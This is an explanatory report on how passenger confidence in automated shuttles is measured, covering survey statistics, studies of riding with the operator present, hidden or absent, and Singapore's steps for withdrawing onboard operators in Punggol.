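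| What the survey measures | Sample question or statement | Who might score high here but low elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | How do you feel about traffic safety on board? | A rider who relies on the operator to step in |
| Personal security | How do you feel about your personal security on board? | A daytime rider who would avoid the shuttle at night |
| Trust in the technology | I trust the technology behind automated vehicles to work correctly | An engineer who is wary of the other passengers |
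| Comfort | I think riding in an automated vehicle would be comfortable | A parent who would not let a child ride alone |
| Willingness to ride again | How often would you use this service on your commute? | A nervous rider with no other way to reach the clinic |
| Willingness to ride with nobody on board | Would you use the service with no operator on board? | A confident rider who finds the shuttle too slow |

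In actual surveys, too, riders rate the same shuttle differently depending on the question. In *User Acceptance of Automated Shuttles in Berlin-Schöneberg*, Nordhoff, de Winter and colleagues (2018) asked people 68 questions just after they had ridden a shuttle that averaged 8 km/h. On a scale from 1 to 6, riders gave an average of 5.40 to the statement that the ride was fun and enjoyable, but only 2.50 to the statement that the shuttle was faster or more efficient than their usual transport.

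The Berlin riders also said what supervision they would prefer. About 52% wanted someone watching from a control room, 34% wanted a member of staff on board, and 15% wanted no supervision. The question began by telling them that driverless vehicles can operate without human supervision, which would tend to encourage the last answer. However, it asked about preference, and someone who prefers supervision might still ride without it.

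The Berlin answers also show that the Tallinn question about riding with "no operator on board" is ambiguous. Some people may imagine an attendant by the door and a remote supervisor, while others may imagine an empty cabin that nobody is monitoring. Machek and Peirce advise describing any future service clearly. They cite a survey that asked when people would use "autonomous transportation", which could have meant a shuttle or a private car.

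The Tallinn question let respondents answer "yes, definitely", "yes, but not now", "maybe" or "no, never". This range was useful because a plain yes or no would have grouped people who want to see more evidence first with people who would board now.

One feature of a shuttle service can raise one survey score and lower another. Riders on the Mcity shuttle liked its low speed because it seemed less risky, but they rated going faster as the most valuable improvement. If a company speeds up its shuttles after a trial, the perceived safety scores from that trial may no longer apply.

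### Turning answers into a score

The simplest measure is a single statement, such as "I felt safe during the ride", that passengers rate on a five- or seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Passengers can answer in seconds, and researchers can compare results across services that use the same wording. However, researchers often report only the percentage who agreed, which leaves out how strongly passengers agreed or disagreed. If 99% agree, half of them could move from "strongly agree" to "agree" after a month of harsh braking, and the reported percentage would stay the same.

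A multi-item scale averages the answers to several questions about the same thing, so one misread question affects the result less. Some statements should be worded so that agreeing with them indicates low confidence. Suppose a rider rates three statements from the simulator study on a scale of 1 to 5: that they trust the technology, would feel relaxed, and would be concerned about safety. A high rating for the third means low confidence, so the researcher subtracts it from 6. Ratings of 4, 4 and 2 become 4, 4 and 4, an average of 4. A rider who gives every statement a 4 without reading it gets 4, 4 and 2, an average of 3.3. Reversing some statements therefore limits the effect of "yea-saying", the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content.

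Researchers usually check whether the questions belong together with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For k questions,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the questions / variance of the total score)

If people who score high on one question also score high on the others, the total score varies much more than scores on the separate questions do, and alpha approaches 1. If the answers are unrelated, alpha is close to zero. Many researchers treat 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value.

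Nordhoff and colleagues grouped their questions by looking for answers that rose and fell together. This produced three scales:

| Scale | Questions | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to use automated shuttles | 24 | 0.94 |
| Opinion of this shuttle and service | 21 | 0.91 |
| Effectiveness compared with existing transport | 6 | 0.74 |

The last scale looks much less reliable than the second, mostly because it has six questions rather than 21. Adding questions raises alpha even when the average correlation between them stays the same. If all the questions have equal variance, the alphas imply an average correlation between questions of about 0.33 in the six-question scale and 0.31 in the 21-question one.

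A high alpha also doesn't show what the questions have in common. Nordhoff and colleagues point out that cheerful people may give high ratings to everything, and that questions may correlate only because they share an answer format. A scale that mixed perceived safety with personal security could have a high alpha and still be useless for deciding whether an attendant can leave.

### Before and after, choices and interviews

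Researchers use before-and-after questionnaires to find out whether riding a shuttle changes people's confidence in it. It is best to survey the same people both times, which is called a panel. If different people answer each time, a rise in confidence may only mean that the second group was more confident to begin with. Machek and Peirce suggest also surveying non-riders in both rounds. If a crash in another city makes everyone warier between rounds, the non-riders' answers will show it, and researchers can allow for the effect.

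Stated preference experiments ask people to choose between imaginary services instead of rating a real one. One card might offer a shuttle with an operator for $4 and another a shuttle with nobody on board for $2. After many such choices with different fares and waiting times, researchers fit a model that gives each option a utility, U. In a common form, the chance of choosing option A over option B is

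P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U_A − U_B)))

Suppose each extra dollar of fare lowers utility by 0.5 and an operator on board raises it by 0.8. An operator is then worth 0.8/0.5, or $1.60 a ride. At equal fares, 69% of people would choose the staffed shuttle. If the unstaffed shuttle cost $2 less, 45% would still choose the staffed one.

This method separates the value passengers place on the operator from the effects of the fare and the wait, which a rating can't do. But participants in the experiment don't have to board an empty shuttle. Machek and Peirce similarly argue that answers to willingness-to-pay questions in free pilots predict behaviour less well because they are hypothetical.

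Interviews are slower, but they can reveal why someone gave a low score. A rider who rated safety 3 out of 7 may be worried about the drivers behind the shuttle, a problem that better braking software could partly solve. The Tallinn team also interviewed the operators and read the chat where they discussed problems during the pilot. This gave the researchers context for the passengers' answers, for instance when an obstacle had forced the operator to take over.

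### What riders do

Nordhoff and colleagues recommend measuring how often people use a shuttle rather than their stated attitudes to using it. Few people ride again out of politeness, because riding takes time. Still, people may ride because they have no alternative, or stay away because walking is faster. A count of repeat riders is most useful when researchers also ask people who stopped riding why they stopped.

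Cameras are another source of evidence. Mcity recorded video and audio of riders' reactions inside its shuttles, tracked patterns of use, and ran a short online survey. Researchers still have to turn such recordings into data, and those at the University of Utah did so systematically.

Over four weeks, Carriero, Crabtree and colleagues (2020), in *Rider trust and the role of the operator in automated shuttles*, studied a shuttle that ran a half-mile campus loop with an operator on board. They collected 70 questionnaires from people about to ride and 236 from people who had ridden. They compared these as separate groups, so any difference in their answers could partly reflect who was in each group. Some questionnaires used positive wording and others negative, which helped identify careless answers.

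People who had ridden more often reported a better experience (Kendall's tau = 0.16), a closer match with their expectations (0.25) and more confidence in reaching their destination (0.22). Kendall's tau compares riders in pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.25 would mean that the more frequent rider gave the higher rating in about 63% of pairs. These correlations are modest, and the cause could run in either direction. Riding may build trust, but people who disliked their first trip are also less likely to take a second.

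The researchers also used the vehicle's own data to find out which riders had been through an emergency stop. Those riders reported a worse experience, had less confidence in the information displays and were more likely to think the shuttle had needed the operator. Any service company could link survey answers to trip records at little cost. A high average may hide low ratings from a small group who were thrown forward in their seats, and their opinions could be the most useful for improving the vehicle.

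Carriero and colleagues also coded cabin video of 19 people who rode more than once. Coders marked when riders chatted casually, asked about the shuttle, used their phones or predicted what the vehicle would do next. Repeat riders chatted more and made more predictions, which the team treated as signs of trust.

These signs depend partly on the operator, who spent more time talking with riders than on any other recorded activity. An equally relaxed rider who was alone in the cabin might sit in silence and appear less trusting. Researchers would then need to recalibrate the measure before comparing staffed and unstaffed rides.

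Video coding also needs its own reliability check, because two people may read the same behaviour differently. A common one is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 80% of clips "relaxed" and agree on 90% of all clips. They would agree on 68% by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The coding is fairly reliable, but less so than 90% agreement suggests.

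### Faces, skin and a comfort knob

If software could recognise fear in a passenger's face, a service company could monitor confidence on every ride without asking anyone. Van Elburg and colleagues tested this with 32 people in a moving simulator. Each person experienced a calm and a more abrupt driving style, with and without a pedestrian crossing in front of the vehicle. They rated their comfort throughout each drive by turning a knob between 0 (extremely uncomfortable) and 10 (extremely comfortable). A camera filmed their faces, and electrodes on their fingers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress.

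The knob readings showed that the drives had the intended effect. Comfort fell during cornering and braking, and fell further with the abrupt driving style. The pedestrian made little difference during calm driving but roughly doubled the drop in comfort during abrupt driving.

The researchers then analysed faces in the most uncomfortable condition, abrupt driving with a pedestrian. They had usable recordings from 24 people, 15 of whom showed no detectable reaction. Of the other nine, eight looked mainly happy, perhaps from relief once the vehicle had stopped. The software detected fear less than any other emotion.

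The software recognises fear less reliably than most other emotions, and glasses or a lowered head hid some faces. But when the researchers checked the videos, they found no visible reactions that the software had missed. Most of these people didn't show their discomfort. They knew they were in a simulator, so a real near miss might produce stronger expressions. Even so, calm faces would be poor evidence that passengers feel safe.

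Skin conductance responded to the driving, but it also rises with motion sickness and mental effort. The researchers trained a model to predict the comfort ratings and tested it on data not used in training. Its average error on the ten-point scale was 1.66 points using skin conductance alone and 1.33 using the vehicle's acceleration alone. Combining the two did not reduce the error below 1.33. The test favoured acceleration because everyone experienced the same few drives.

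A shuttle already records its own acceleration, so a company could use that data to identify many uncomfortable trips without attaching electrodes to passengers. However, the data would not show whether a passenger was frightened of the person in the next seat.

### Singapore's surveys

Singapore has surveyed both residents and riders. At a roadshow in September 2025, the acting transport minister said that more than two-thirds of people in a recent ministry survey supported the plans for automated vehicles (*Speech by Mr Jeffrey Siow*). Mothership's *Punggol’s East–West self-driving shuttles begin community rides* (2026) gives the results of a Land Transport Authority (LTA) survey of Punggol residents that autumn. The LTA published figures for riders in *Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol Open for Public Rides* (2026) and in its July announcement.

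| When | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | About 900 Punggol residents | Three in four were comfortable with riding in automated vehicles; more than half thought the vehicles would improve road safety |
| January–March 2026 | Invited riders, about 740 in all | 99% of feedback said they would recommend the service |
| July 2026 | About 900 people after a ride, some 270 of them Punggol residents | 99% felt safe and would recommend the ride |

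Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from asking only some people. If the July respondents were a random sample of riders, the usual formula for a 95% interval would work poorly, because 99% is so close to the maximum. Wilson's formula is better. With p as the observed share, n as the number of respondents and z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 98.1% to 99.5% for 99% of 900 people, and from about 72% to 78% for three in four of 900 residents. Sampling error is therefore small in both surveys and can't explain the gap between their results.

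The first survey asked residents whether they were comfortable with riding in automated vehicles, while the second asked riders whether they had felt safe on a particular trip, so the gap does not show that riding raised confidence from 75% to 99%. Most of the July respondents also lived outside Punggol. Among those who answered, this probably made little difference, because only about nine people fell outside the 99%. Even if all nine were Punggol residents, about 97% of the residents who answered would still have felt safe. But the July results omit residents who never took a ride.

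In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 residents are confident about the shuttle and 400 are uneasy. Half of the confident residents try it, and all 300 feel safe. Only 20 of the uneasy residents try it, and 10 feel safe. A survey of every rider would find that 310 out of 320, or 97%, felt safe, although 40% of residents were uneasy. Surveying ten times as many riders would reduce the margin of error around 97%, but would not bring the result closer to the opinion of residents as a whole.

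Some people don't ride the shuttle for reasons unrelated to fear, such as having a car, not knowing where it goes or being unable to board. Machek and Peirce note that volunteers tend to be early adopters, while disabled people and those on low incomes, who may benefit most, are often under-represented. Researchers can give more weight to groups with too few respondents, such as older people, but to correct for curiosity or nerves in the same way, they need to know how common these are among residents who don't ride.

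Free rides also affect who uses the shuttles. In March the LTA expected to charge a flat fare of S$4 from the middle of the year, but in July the fixed-route rides were still free. People are more willing to recommend a free outing than one that costs S$4, and if there is a fare, most passengers may be people who need to get somewhere. Samuel Chng wrote in a Straits Times opinion piece, *The free ride on an autonomous shuttle is not the point* (2026), that the free rides were meant to build public trust. The survey results therefore come from rides that were also intended to improve those results.

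Novelty can raise scores for a while. In Berlin, people who worked on the campus rated the shuttle less effective than visitors did, perhaps because they had seen it many times. Asking Punggol riders again after their tenth trip would show whether their enthusiasm lasts.

Politeness is harder to detect. In Berlin, the staff member who had just explained and supervised the ride also handed out the tablets for the questionnaire, and few people would want to tell that person they had been frightened. Respondents also agreed, on average, that they would choose the shuttle as a greener form of transport even if it cost more, although about three-quarters of them normally walked around the campus. Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that some may have agreed without thinking, but add that people who walk on the campus may drive to get there. An anonymous online form might get franker answers, but fewer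 people would fill it in, and they would remember the ride less clearly.

The rides covered only some conditions. When Grab's first route opened to invited residents in January, its shuttles ran on weekdays from 9:30 am to 5 pm, so those riders' answers provide little evidence about personal security late on a Saturday night. Every Punggol rider also had an operator on board, so the 99% may include people who trusted the operator more than the vehicle.

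Confidence can also change quickly. Four months after the July survey, CNA's *Punggol residents concerned about AV safety after two near misses* (2026) found that parents of young children were particularly worried after the near miss with the schoolgirl, although residents were open to the trials continuing. A post-ride survey would leave out any of these parents who had never ridden a shuttle, even though their children cross the road in front of it.

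## What passengers say with an operator present, hidden or absent

Every passenger who contributed to Singapore's 99% had an operator on board, so the figure doesn't show how they would feel without one. Researchers elsewhere have tried to get closer to that situation by asking people to imagine an unstaffed bus, questioning riders who could see an operator, disguising the operator as a note-taker and, in a few cases, having passengers ride with no staff on board.

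### Imagined rides

The sharpest drop in willingness to ride appears in *Transit user perceptions of driverless buses* (Dong, DiScenna and Guerra, 2019), a survey of 891 people in a University of Pennsylvania transit-pass scheme. Two-thirds said they would ride a driverless bus with a transit employee on board, but only 13% would ride one without. If everyone in that 13% would also ride with an employee, removing the employee would deter about four in five of the willing passengers.

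The employee in the question would both monitor the vehicle and provide customer service, so the drop can't show whether people wanted someone to watch the road or someone to deal with an aggressive passenger. It also gives no estimate for a bus with an attendant but no operator, which is a likely intermediate step. The answers are also old, since National Academies' *Literature Review* lists the paper under 2017, before any American city had a driverless taxi service open to the general public.

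*People's Attitudes Toward Automated Vehicle and Transit Integration* (Song, Chitturi and colleagues, 2021) reports 266 online responses collected between April and June 2019 in Eau Claire and Janesville, two small urban areas of Wisconsin. On a fully automated transit vehicle with no operator, 48% of respondents would not feel comfortable and 27% were unsure, leaving about a quarter who would. With an operator on board, about 70% would feel comfortable.

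The comparison is not exact, because the vehicle with an operator was only "mostly automated". Some respondents may have preferred it because the machine did less of the driving. More than three-quarters of respondents never used public transport, so many were judging a service they might not use with or without an operator. The 27% who were unsure could decide either way once they had seen a shuttle work, and a survey that forced them to choose would have hidden their uncertainty.

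Researchers still ask people about imagined rides. *Effects of vehicle-related and contextual factors on passengers’ intentions* (Ferriès, Caroux and colleagues, 2025) used scenarios about a fully driverless shuttle, varying the social presence on board, the speed, the direction of the seats and the information passengers received. Scenarios let researchers change one feature at a time, which is hard to do on a real route, but people may react differently to a real stranger in the next seat than to an imagined one.

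### Rides with the operator in view

Adeel, Gangoiti and colleagues (2024), in *Passenger Experiences Onboard the Mi-Link Autonomous Bus Services*, analysed 119 questionnaires and 12 interviews from 2023 with passengers who had ridden the MultiCAV minibus in Oxfordshire. The questionnaires came from the second route, to the railway station, and date from between 12 June and 21 July (Clayton, Parkhurst and colleagues, 2024, *Passenger experiences of an Autonomous Bus service*). Of the 115 people who answered the safety questions, 88% agreed that they felt safe "because there was a human operator onboard", and 47% agreed strongly.

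The wording makes this figure hard to interpret. Passengers should have disagreed if they felt safe for reasons unrelated to the operator, or if they felt unsafe despite the operator. Those who agreed may have had other reasons for feeling safe, since 88% also said they felt safe at low speed. Nearly everyone valued the operator, but the questionnaire doesn't show how many would have felt unsafe without one.

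The interviews are more useful on this point. The team asked the three interviewees from the second route whether they would feel anxious with no operator on board, and all three had doubts. One said they would not have worried much if a bus had simply turned up without a driver, but after riding it and seeing the operator take over what seemed like 60% of the time, they would now be slightly more nervous. Another wanted to see more journeys with the blue light on, which showed that the minibus was driving itself.

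The operators' frequent takeovers reassured these passengers about that day's journey but made them doubt whether the minibus could manage alone. A shuttle company that advertises its attentive operators may therefore raise the safety scores passengers give it now, while making them more worried about the operators being withdrawn.

Most respondents were probably more receptive to an automated minibus than the general public. Their average age was 37, 60% were men, and 63% described themselves as often among the first to try new technology. Still, 84% were travelling to or from the station and only 13% had come just to try the minibus, so the trial was closer to ordinary public transport than most trials are.

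In Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Autonomous Shuttle Passenger Survey* (2021), 57 of 113 riders in a Cambridge trial were positive when asked whether the technology could be a safe alternative to manual driving on busier routes, while 30 were negative. People may be content to ride on a quiet road with an operator and still not want the same shuttle in heavy traffic.

In Cary, North Carolina, a shuttle carried 1,718 passengers round a park on weekdays between March and June 2023. Sheykhfard, Azmoodeh and colleagues studied what made people want to ride again in *Exploring factors influencing user Re-ride intentions in shared autonomous shuttle vehicles* (2025). According to the US transport department's summary, *Survey Data from Automated Shuttle Pilot in North Carolina* (2026), 77.9% of the 204 respondents intended to use the shuttle again. The strongest predictor was how timely and efficient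 they found it.

The survey also covered the attendant on board, but the summary includes no separate figure for the attendant's effect on whether passengers wanted to ride again. Even a strong effect would be hard to apply to withdrawal. If every respondent had met an attendant, the survey could compare good encounters with poor ones, but not staffed shuttles with unstaffed ones. The importance of timeliness suggests that withdrawal could put passengers off even if it doesn't frighten them. They may stop using an unstaffed shuttle if it runs late because it has to wait for remote help each time it gets stuck.

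### A hidden operator in Berlin

For *Passenger opinions of the perceived safety and interaction with automated shuttles*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2020) took 119 people on 62 rides around an office campus in Berlin. On every ride, the researchers introduced the onboard operator as a "minute writer" who was there to take notes. An interviewer on board asked questions during the rides, which lasted 37 minutes on average.

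Disguising the operator as a note-taker controls for passengers' belief that someone on board is ready to brake. If they accept the disguise, any confidence they have must come from something else, such as the vehicle, the low speed or trust in the company behind it.

Riders rated their worry from 1 (not at all worried) to 6 (extremely worried). The average was 1.68 for their own safety and 2.57 for the safety of people outside the shuttle. Some explained that they didn't know how the shuttle detected pedestrians and cyclists. A survey that covers only passengers' own safety would miss the larger worry.

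On 28 of the 62 rides, somebody pressed the emergency button, usually to see what would happen. The interviewer had told passengers that they could. Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that passengers may have pressed it out of curiosity, distrust, or a feeling of responsibility because nobody seemed to be in charge. On an unstaffed public service, curious passengers could cause hard stops that alarm other passengers.

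Riders knew that two people from the project were with them, who would have helped if a passenger had fallen ill or become threatening. The study therefore approximates removing an operator much better than removing an attendant. Riders also knew that they were on a campus, in a shuttle that averaged 10 km/h, and several said they might feel differently on a public road. The operator sometimes had to move a parked bicycle or steer round it, which could reveal that a person was in control.

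The team recruited participants from earlier car-sharing and electric-vehicle projects and from an online group for people who wanted to ride in an automated vehicle, so their low worry is unsurprising. The study also had no comparison group that knew who the note-taker really was. Telling a random half of the riders, on the same shuttle and route, would have shown how much that knowledge mattered.

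### Nobody from the company on board

*Factors Influencing and Contributing to Perceived Safety of Passengers* (Luger-Bazinger, Zankl and colleagues, 2021) reports on 16 people who rode a shuttle with no operator on board near Salzburg in September 2019. The rides took place on a closed proving ground with no other traffic, because Austrian rules required an operator on public roads. The track was 150 metres long and a ride took about 90 seconds. Staff in a control room, out of the passengers' sight, could start and stop the shuttle and switch on video and sound from the cabin. The passengers knew about this supervision and the emergency button.

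Each person took four rides, always in the same order:

1. **Alone.** The passenger travelled from one stop to another with nobody else on board.
2. **With a disruptive passenger.** An actor played loud music, came too close and waved his arms about.
3. **With too many people.** More passengers wanted to board than the six allowed, and each had to decide whether to squeeze in or wait.
4. **With a breakdown.** The shuttle stopped abruptly between stops and stayed there for about six minutes. If nobody had contacted the control room after a minute, an announcement explained that there was a technical problem.

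After each ride, passengers rated how safe they had felt. Across all four rides, 73% of the answers were "very safe" and 27% were "safe". Nobody chose "less safe" or "not safe", even after the breakdown.

Sixteen people are too few to rule out that a substantial minority would feel uneasy. If they had been a random sample of the public, the 95% upper bound on the share who would feel less than safe would be 17%. But they were volunteers who answered notices in local newspapers and on the project's website. Thirteen were men and nine were over 60.

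The second ride was a mild test of personal security. The researchers meant the actor to cause only a minor inconvenience, and at least one passenger realised that he was acting. Only 16% of the answers about what affected people's sense of safety on that ride mentioned him. The ride is a poor guide to how someone would feel after ten minutes with an aggressive stranger, because the encounter lasted only ninety seconds and was supervised.

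The passengers still wanted access to a person. All of them would want to contact the control room after an unexpected stop, and 11 would in an emergency or if another passenger harassed them. Only five would for route information. Asked what would make them feel safer, they made 45 suggestions, nearly half of which concerned contact with the control room, including faster connections and clearer speech. One passenger wanted a staff member on board throughout. The high ratings therefore apply to a shuttle whose passengers expected someone in the control room to answer their calls.

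Terhills, a Belgian leisure resort, started a regular shuttle service in November 2022 with operators on board and has run it without them since April 2023. *Are you feeling safe on-board our autonomous shuttles?* (2023) reports that 699 users rated the service 4.58 out of 5 for safety. In a separate survey of 125 people who had not used the shuttles, nobody gave safety as a reason for not riding.

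Those results end in late April 2023, so they mostly cover the period before the change. The average combines rides with and without an operator, and the researchers said it was too early to judge the effect of removing the operator. The survey of non-users is still valuable because most shuttle studies leave them out. By the rule of three, its result puts an upper bound of about 2.4% on the share of similar non-users who stayed away for safety reasons. However, visitors to a holiday resort may be more relaxed than commuters, and some may not have known that the operators were leaving.

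### Braking and familiarity

*Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 161 people before and after a shuttle ride in Dunedin, Florida, between May and July 2022. An operator was on board, and a research assistant counted every abrupt brake. The more often the shuttle braked abruptly, the more likely passengers were to become less comfortable with it.

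The team modelled whether each rider's comfort fell, rose or stayed the same. For someone with a commute of no more than 30 minutes and an income of no more than $100,000, the published coefficients give the chance of a fall after n abrupt brakes as

P(fall) = e^(−2.52 + 1.99n) / [1 + e^(−0.91) + e^(−2.52 + 1.99n)]

This works out at about 5% with no abrupt braking, 29% after one abrupt brake and 75% after two. The model assumes that each brake multiplies the odds of a fall by the same amount, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a fall clearly becomes more likely with more abrupt braking, which fits the poorer ratings that Carriero and colleagues found after emergency stops in Utah.

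The Dunedin shuttle braked for overtaking vehicles, for grass and branches, and when it lost communication. Once, another vehicle hit it from behind just after it had braked. Nobody was hurt, but all four participants on board became more negative about riding in the shuttle and about driving near it. Four people are too few to measure the effect of a crash, but a collision on an unstaffed shuttle would probably damage confidence at least as much.

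Withdrawing the operator could change how smooth the ride is. Some MultiCAV passengers noticed sudden braking when control passed from the automation to the operator, and those jolts would disappear. The minibus also braked abruptly when it detected a potential hazard, which withdrawing the operator would not prevent. Fewer passengers on the same service felt safe at high speed (72%) than at low speed (88%).

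Familiarity seems to increase trust when the ride goes well. In Cary, the share of respondents who strongly agreed that automated vehicles were safe rose from 14.2% before riding to 34.8% afterwards. Both ratings appear to come from a single online questionnaire, in which case people had to remember what they thought before the ride. Surveys for the Michigan campus shuttle, published by Mcity (2020), found that 86% of riders and 66% of non-riders trusted the technology, but people who already trusted it were probably more likely to ride.

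Near Salzburg, passengers mentioned the shuttle's driving style less often in later rides. Luger-Bazinger and colleagues attribute this to growing experience. However, the later rides also had overcrowding and a breakdown, which gave people other things to write about. Varying the order of the rides between groups of passengers would have separated the two explanations.

### Gender, age, disability and night travel

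Studies disagree about who feels less safe, partly because they asked people to judge different things:

| Study | What people judged | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Willingness to ride imagined driverless buses | Men more willing | People aged 18 to 34 more willing |
| Song and colleagues | An imagined automated bus with no operator | Men more willing | No clear difference |
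| Long and colleagues | Comfort as a rider, before the ride | No clear difference | People over 60 less comfortable |
| Adeel and colleagues | Safety on a ride with an operator | No clear difference | People under 30 more likely to feel safe at high speed |
| *Are you feeling safe on-board our autonomous shuttles?* | The Terhills service overall | Women gave higher scores | Older people gave higher scores |

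In the Wisconsin survey, men had about three times the odds of giving a more favourable answer about riding without an operator, compared with others of similar education, income and attitudes. If 18% of women were comfortable with the idea, that ratio would mean about 41% of men were.

The gender gap is clear in the imagined rides but absent or reversed among people who used a shuttle. Riding may reduce the gap, or the most worried women may have chosen not to ride. At Terhills no non-user mentioned safety, which supports the first explanation, at least at a resort. The age differences are harder to explain, and some may be due to chance. If the MultiCAV team compared three personal characteristics across all three safety statements and five manoeuvres, about one of its 24 comparisons would appear significant by chance.

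None of these rides tested how passengers feel late at night in a shuttle with no staff. *Safety and security perception in shared autonomous shuttles*, by Bolzmacher, Panëels and colleagues, reviews earlier research, which suggests that passengers feel more vulnerable to crime and are less willing to travel when there is no driver, especially at night. According to the review, women feel more comfortable when they can see security measures such as cameras and emergency alerts.

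In a January 2026 paper, Bolzmacher and colleagues added an online survey that showed 32 women and 34 men, most of them French, mock-ups of screens a driverless shuttle might use. Of the 66, 58 wanted the screen to display a phone number for the remote operator. Both men and women rejected showing where other passengers would get on or off, and women were more concerned about the loss of privacy. Such a display could let a harasser see where someone is about to get off.

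Women were also more likely to prefer discreet security features that avoid confrontation. An intercom that broadcasts a call for help to the whole cabin isn't discreet, because the person causing the trouble can hear it too. A silent alert might do more for personal security, as long as the passenger can tell that somebody has received it. The team also tested screens on a closed track, but 11 of the 12 participants were men and an operator drove the shuttle with a joystick, so that test can't show how women would feel without staff.

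There is even less evidence on disabled passengers. The MultiCAV, Berlin and Salzburg results don't report their answers separately, so a high average could include wheelchair users who felt unsafe, or no wheelchair users at all. The older and disabled riders in Detroit regarded the operator as essential, so the Salzburg result shouldn't be applied to everyone. A passenger who needs help to get off has good reason to worry about a six-minute breakdown, even if the shuttle drives well.

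### Confidence after withdrawal

Most people who imagined an unstaffed bus were reluctant or unsure, while everyone who rode without staff near Salzburg felt safe. Both results can be right. The people in Philadelphia and Wisconsin had to picture the service and may have imagined something worse than they would get. The Salzburg volunteers took a short ride at a test site, monitored from a control room, which gave them better conditions than a busy public route would offer.

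The studies suggest that many willing passengers could feel safe without an operator on a slow, smooth shuttle if they could reach a person quickly. They don't show how much confidence would drop among all current passengers. Subtracting one study's percentage from another's wouldn't measure that drop, because the questions, vehicles and people differ.

The drop would probably be larger on a service where passengers still see frequent takeovers. It could also vary with the time of day, even if the vehicle drives equally well day and night. Before withdrawing the operator, a company could let passengers experience the shuttle managing on its own, for instance by having the operator sit away from the controls and showing on a screen when the shuttle is driving itself. The company would also have to report days when the automation performed poorly, or passengers would have no reason to believe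 its reports of good performance.

Post-ride survey scores could stay high after the operator is withdrawn, even if passengers' confidence falls. Suppose 97 of a shuttle's 100 regular passengers feel safe with an operator on board. The operator leaves, 30 passengers stop riding because they are uneasy, and 68 of the remaining 70 feel safe. The score is still 97%, but it leaves out the 30 who stopped riding. To detect this, the company needs to survey the same people before and after the change, including those who no longer ride.

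## What authorities require and how recent withdrawals were made

Of the jurisdictions compared here, only Singapore makes public acceptance a formal condition for withdrawing the operator. Elsewhere the decision depends on how the vehicle drives, how well the service company is organised and what remote supervisors can do. In the United States, the law may leave the decision to the company.

### Singapore's five steps

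In Singapore, the *Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules 2017* (2017) allow the Land Transport Authority (LTA) to require, as a condition of a permit, that a person sit in the vehicle, monitor it and take over if necessary. The LTA can set different conditions for different vehicles, so it can let one shuttle run without an operator while requiring operators on the rest.

The Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles* describes how a company can qualify for driverless service. The company needs a realistic plan, and its vehicle model must have a strong record in similar services, with several vehicles over at least a year. It then has to complete five steps:

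1. **Closed-circuit test.** The vehicle performs basic manoeuvres at CETRAN, the testing centre at Nanyang Technological University, on a two-hectare site that imitates Singapore's roads.
2. **Demonstration.** The company shows the vehicle running at the place where it will work.
3. **Document review.** Assessors examine how the company will manage the service.
4. **Remote operations assessment.** Assessors check the control centre's equipment, set-up and procedures.
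5. **Deployment readiness assessment.** The vehicle runs on its approved route for a period while the LTA assesses the data. An operator stays on board to intervene if necessary.

The last step tests the vehicle and the control centre together before anyone relies on them without an operator on board. None of the five steps specifically addresses passengers who need help, although the document review may cover them. The company's overseas record qualifies it for the process, but the vehicle must still pass tests on the local route.

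Vehicles without such a record follow a developmental track and must keep an operator on board throughout. To drive in heavy traffic or through complex junctions, they must also pass a harder test that includes simulation, advanced manoeuvres and driving on public roads. To run without an operator, they must then keep a good record for a fixed period, present a viable plan and join the main track. The LTA does not state how long that period is.

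The scheme has changed. Slides from 2024 by Niels de Boer describe three milestones. The last covered testing in complex surroundings with no safety driver, or with one who had only limited control. The current main track instead ends with a continuous assessment on the route the vehicle will serve.

### How Punggol admitted passengers

The Punggol shuttles first had to pass the closed-circuit test. They then drove the routes without passengers while engineers mapped the streets, calibrated the sensors and checked the artificial intelligence models, and the operators learned how the vehicles behaved. Grab began free rides for invited residents on 12 January 2026, and the Land Transport Authority opened the service to the public on 1 April.

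When the LTA announced the public opening, it cited more than 25,000 km of automated driving by Grab's shuttles and early riders' willingness to recommend them. Even if no one was injured over that distance, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 120 injuries per million km. That bound may be acceptable for admitting passengers with an operator on board, but it would be far too weak for withdrawing the operator.

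All of these stages had an operator on board. In the Ministry of Transport's *Oral Reply by Senior Minister of State for Transport Ms Sun Xueling* (2025), the government told Parliament that operators would be on board "for a start", but gave no end date. Progress through the stages therefore shows that the LTA was willing to let more people ride, but it is weak evidence of how close the shuttles are to running without operators.

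### Metrics without published thresholds

In May 2026 a member of Parliament, Alex Yeo, asked whether the deployment readiness assessment had specific, quantifiable safety metrics and what they were. In the Ministry of Transport's *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making* (2026), Jeffrey Siow replied that vehicles must meet both technical and public acceptance metrics before they may carry passengers and eventually run without operators. He gave two examples, both technical. The vehicle must cover enough distance on its actual route without the operator having to intervene, and it must handle the traffic situations in its approved area.

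The reply gave no figures. The national guidelines for automated vehicles, Technical Reference 68, date from 2021 and were under review. The LTA has since begun publishing quarterly totals. Those Xinhua reported in December cover distance, rides and incidents, but don't include distance driven without intervention or a threshold for it.

A threshold would also need a rule for counting the distance. The LTA might require one unbroken run of a certain length, or a low rate of interventions over all the driving in a fixed period. A single run is much easier to achieve by luck. If interventions happen at random, once every m km on average, the average distance a shuttle drives before completing its first unbroken run of L km is

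E = m(e^(L/m) − 1)

A shuttle that needs an intervention every 100 km on average would drive about 1,900 km, on average, before completing 300 km without one. On Punggol's 10 km loop, which takes about 35 minutes, one shuttle running eight hours a day could cover that distance in two weeks. If the company may keep trying until it succeeds, such a test would reveal little, because the shuttle could pass while still needing an intervention about once every ten loops. A test that counted every intervention over a fixed period, with one software version, would be much harder to pass by chance.

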